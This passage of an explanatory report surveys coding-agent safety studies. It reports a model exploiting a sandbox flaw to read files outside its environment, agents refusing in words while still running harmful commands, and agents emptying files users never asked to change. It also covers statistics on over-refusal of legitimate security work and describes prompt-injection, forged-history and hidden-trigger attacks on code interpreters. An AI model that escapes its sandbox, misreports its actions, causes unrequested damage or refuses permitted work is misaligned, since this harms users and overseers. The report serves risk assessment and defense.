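| Open Interpreter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2 | 1.1 |
| Open Interpreter | GPT-4o | 69.3 | 5.7 |
| Open Interpreter | GPT-5-mini | 48.0 | 22.5 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.0 | 12.4 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | CodeLlama 13B version | 52.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | CodeLlama 7B version | 51.4 | 10.8 |
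| OpenCodeInterpreter | DeepSeek 6.7B version | 49.3 | 14.3 |

Attackers succeeded least often against GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, which also rejected requests most often. In the remaining 29.5 percent of its tests, it complied with the request but the checks found no harmful change. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ba and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's greater skill at following instructions, including an attacker's.

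Attack success also varied with how the prompt presented the harmful program. Averaged over the six models, attacks succeeded 62.5 percent of the time when the prompt described the program step by step, 55.6 percent when it gave an ordinary instruction, and 48.4 percent when it included the code. Ba and colleagues suggest that a description resembles a normal programming task, while finished code contains recognizable danger signs. Part of the gap probably comes from OpenCodeInterpreter's scanner, which looks for forbidden code, rather than from the models' willingness to comply.

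These averages also combine attacks of very different difficulty. In some tests the attacker only made the request, while in others they could forge the conversation's history, insert instructions into a tool's results, or add a hidden trigger to the model's basic instructions. A stranger who could rewrite those basic instructions in ChatGPT would already have deep access to OpenAI's systems.

The tool-result attacks most closely resemble a hidden instruction in a document. But on OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's program with a malicious one just before it ran, so the model had no chance to refuse. On Open Interpreter, the model had to read the injected text and write the harmful code itself. GPT-5-mini did so successfully in 58.3 percent of those tests. This is the study's most useful figure for judging how a model handles a poisoned document.

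### Refusals in words

Ba and colleagues checked the container because a model can say it can't help and still run the code. The command and the reply are separate pieces of output, so a model may run a command that deletes a file, receive the result, and only then identify the request as harmful and refuse. A judge that reads only the final reply would record this as safe behavior.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model may agree to an action that never happens. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested command-line coding agents with skills that contained harmful instructions. It counted an agent's stated intention to comply as a breach, and by that measure 362 of the 471 skills written by GPT-5-mini (76.9 percent) succeeded against the agent Qwen Code. The log of commands that ran was nearly empty because the researchers stopped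 each test after 120 seconds, often before the agent had run any. They treat the log as a minimum and warn against reading it as a sign that the agent was cautious.

Even when harmful code is confirmed to have run, it may do no lasting damage, because hosted programs usually work on copies. Some of CIBER's scenarios, such as listing the files in a folder, would be ordinary in a hosted tool, where a model often has to list files before it can analyze them. The danger is much greater when the container holds the only copy of some data, shares a resource with other accounts or can connect to outside systems.

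A model can also avoid harm without refusing. GPT-5-mini refused less often when given harmful code directly than when given an ordinary instruction. Ba and colleagues think it may have been rewriting the code to make it harmless, as if fixing a bug.

### Newer models

Neither CIRCLE nor CIBER covers a current frontier model, so the best recent evidence about refusals comes from providers' own tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models, and that it resisted injected instructions better than any earlier Claude model on an outside test. On single harmful requests of all kinds, it gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent models.

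The card also reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but it is still a reason not to rely on the model to protect its own sandbox.

Models can do harm even when a request gives them no reason to refuse. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 150 ordinary tasks and checks each result for both task completion and a particular kind of damage. In its opening example, a user wants a script that merges two files and can safely run more than once. The agent meets the second condition by emptying one of the original files, which the user never asked it to change.

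The four frontier models completed 95 percent of the tasks on average, but only 37 percent without the damage. The share of tasks completed with damage was 51 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol, 54 percent for GPT-5.5-Pro, 56 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 72 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

These rates don't apply to everyday work, because Chen and colleagues changed the wording of existing tasks until a weaker model caused damage, then kept the best of those cases. The study is still good evidence that stronger models make many of the same mistakes. Training a model to refuse more wouldn't help with any of these tasks, because all the requests were legitimate. A sandbox that works on copies would limit the damage, though the user might still download the flawed script and run it on their own computer.

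### What the tests establish about deployed products

| Study | Did the code run? | Whose environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bhatt and colleagues | No | None |
| Wan and colleagues | No | None |
| Chua | Yes | OpenAI's and Google's hosted tools |
| Ba and colleagues | Yes | The researchers' container |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | The researchers' sandbox |

Only CIRCLE tested hosted tools, and it covered only resource exhaustion. It suggests only that in mid-2025 OpenAI's and Google's models seldom refused heavy workloads, leaving the sandbox to contain the load. CIBER's results don't give a success rate for attacks on ChatGPT or Claude, which have different models, instructions, filters and sandboxes, but they show that a model's training alone is a weak barrier when the software around it blocks almost nothing.

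The percentages also can't be compared across studies. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, including CIRCLE and the CyberSecEval family. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and use different definitions of harm. None reports a standard measure of agreement among judges on what counts as a refusal. CIRCLE's only judge was GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models tested.

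Young and Moody also cite their own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, which nearly always refused to explain harmful topics but more often agreed to write the corresponding programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If that pattern holds more widely, a provider's refusal rate for harmful chat questions poorly predicts what its code tool will do.

### The cost of refusing legitimate work

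Security staff routinely ask for things that sound like attacks, such as scanning their own company's network. Bhatt and colleagues measured how often models refused borderline but harmless security requests. Several models refused less than 15 percent of them, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70 percent.

Filters involve the same tradeoff. Wan and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caused false refusals for 2 percent of borderline requests when it checked only the model's answers, and 10 percent when it also checked the requests. The stricter setup cut compliance with general cyberattack requests by about half, a much weaker result than its perfect score on interpreter abuse.

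False refusals have since become rarer in some tests. A LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and that cybersecurity was one of the main problem areas. An analyst who sends 1,000 such requests would get about two refusals at 0.23 percent, compared with 100 at 10 percent. The tests used different questions, so this comparison is only rough.

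Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders often need to do, but continued to block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

Some refusals now come from separate filters rather than the model itself. When a filter stops a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95 percent of sessions involve no such switch, but describes the filters as apparently "quite sensitive". For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but chose to keep blocking some harmless work because the model is better at hacking.

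Anthropic also varies the safeguards by customer. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and organizations doing beneficial security work can apply for Mythos. This is fairer to professional defenders than one strict setting for everyone, but a student learning the same skills without an organization to apply through still gets Fable, the stricter version.
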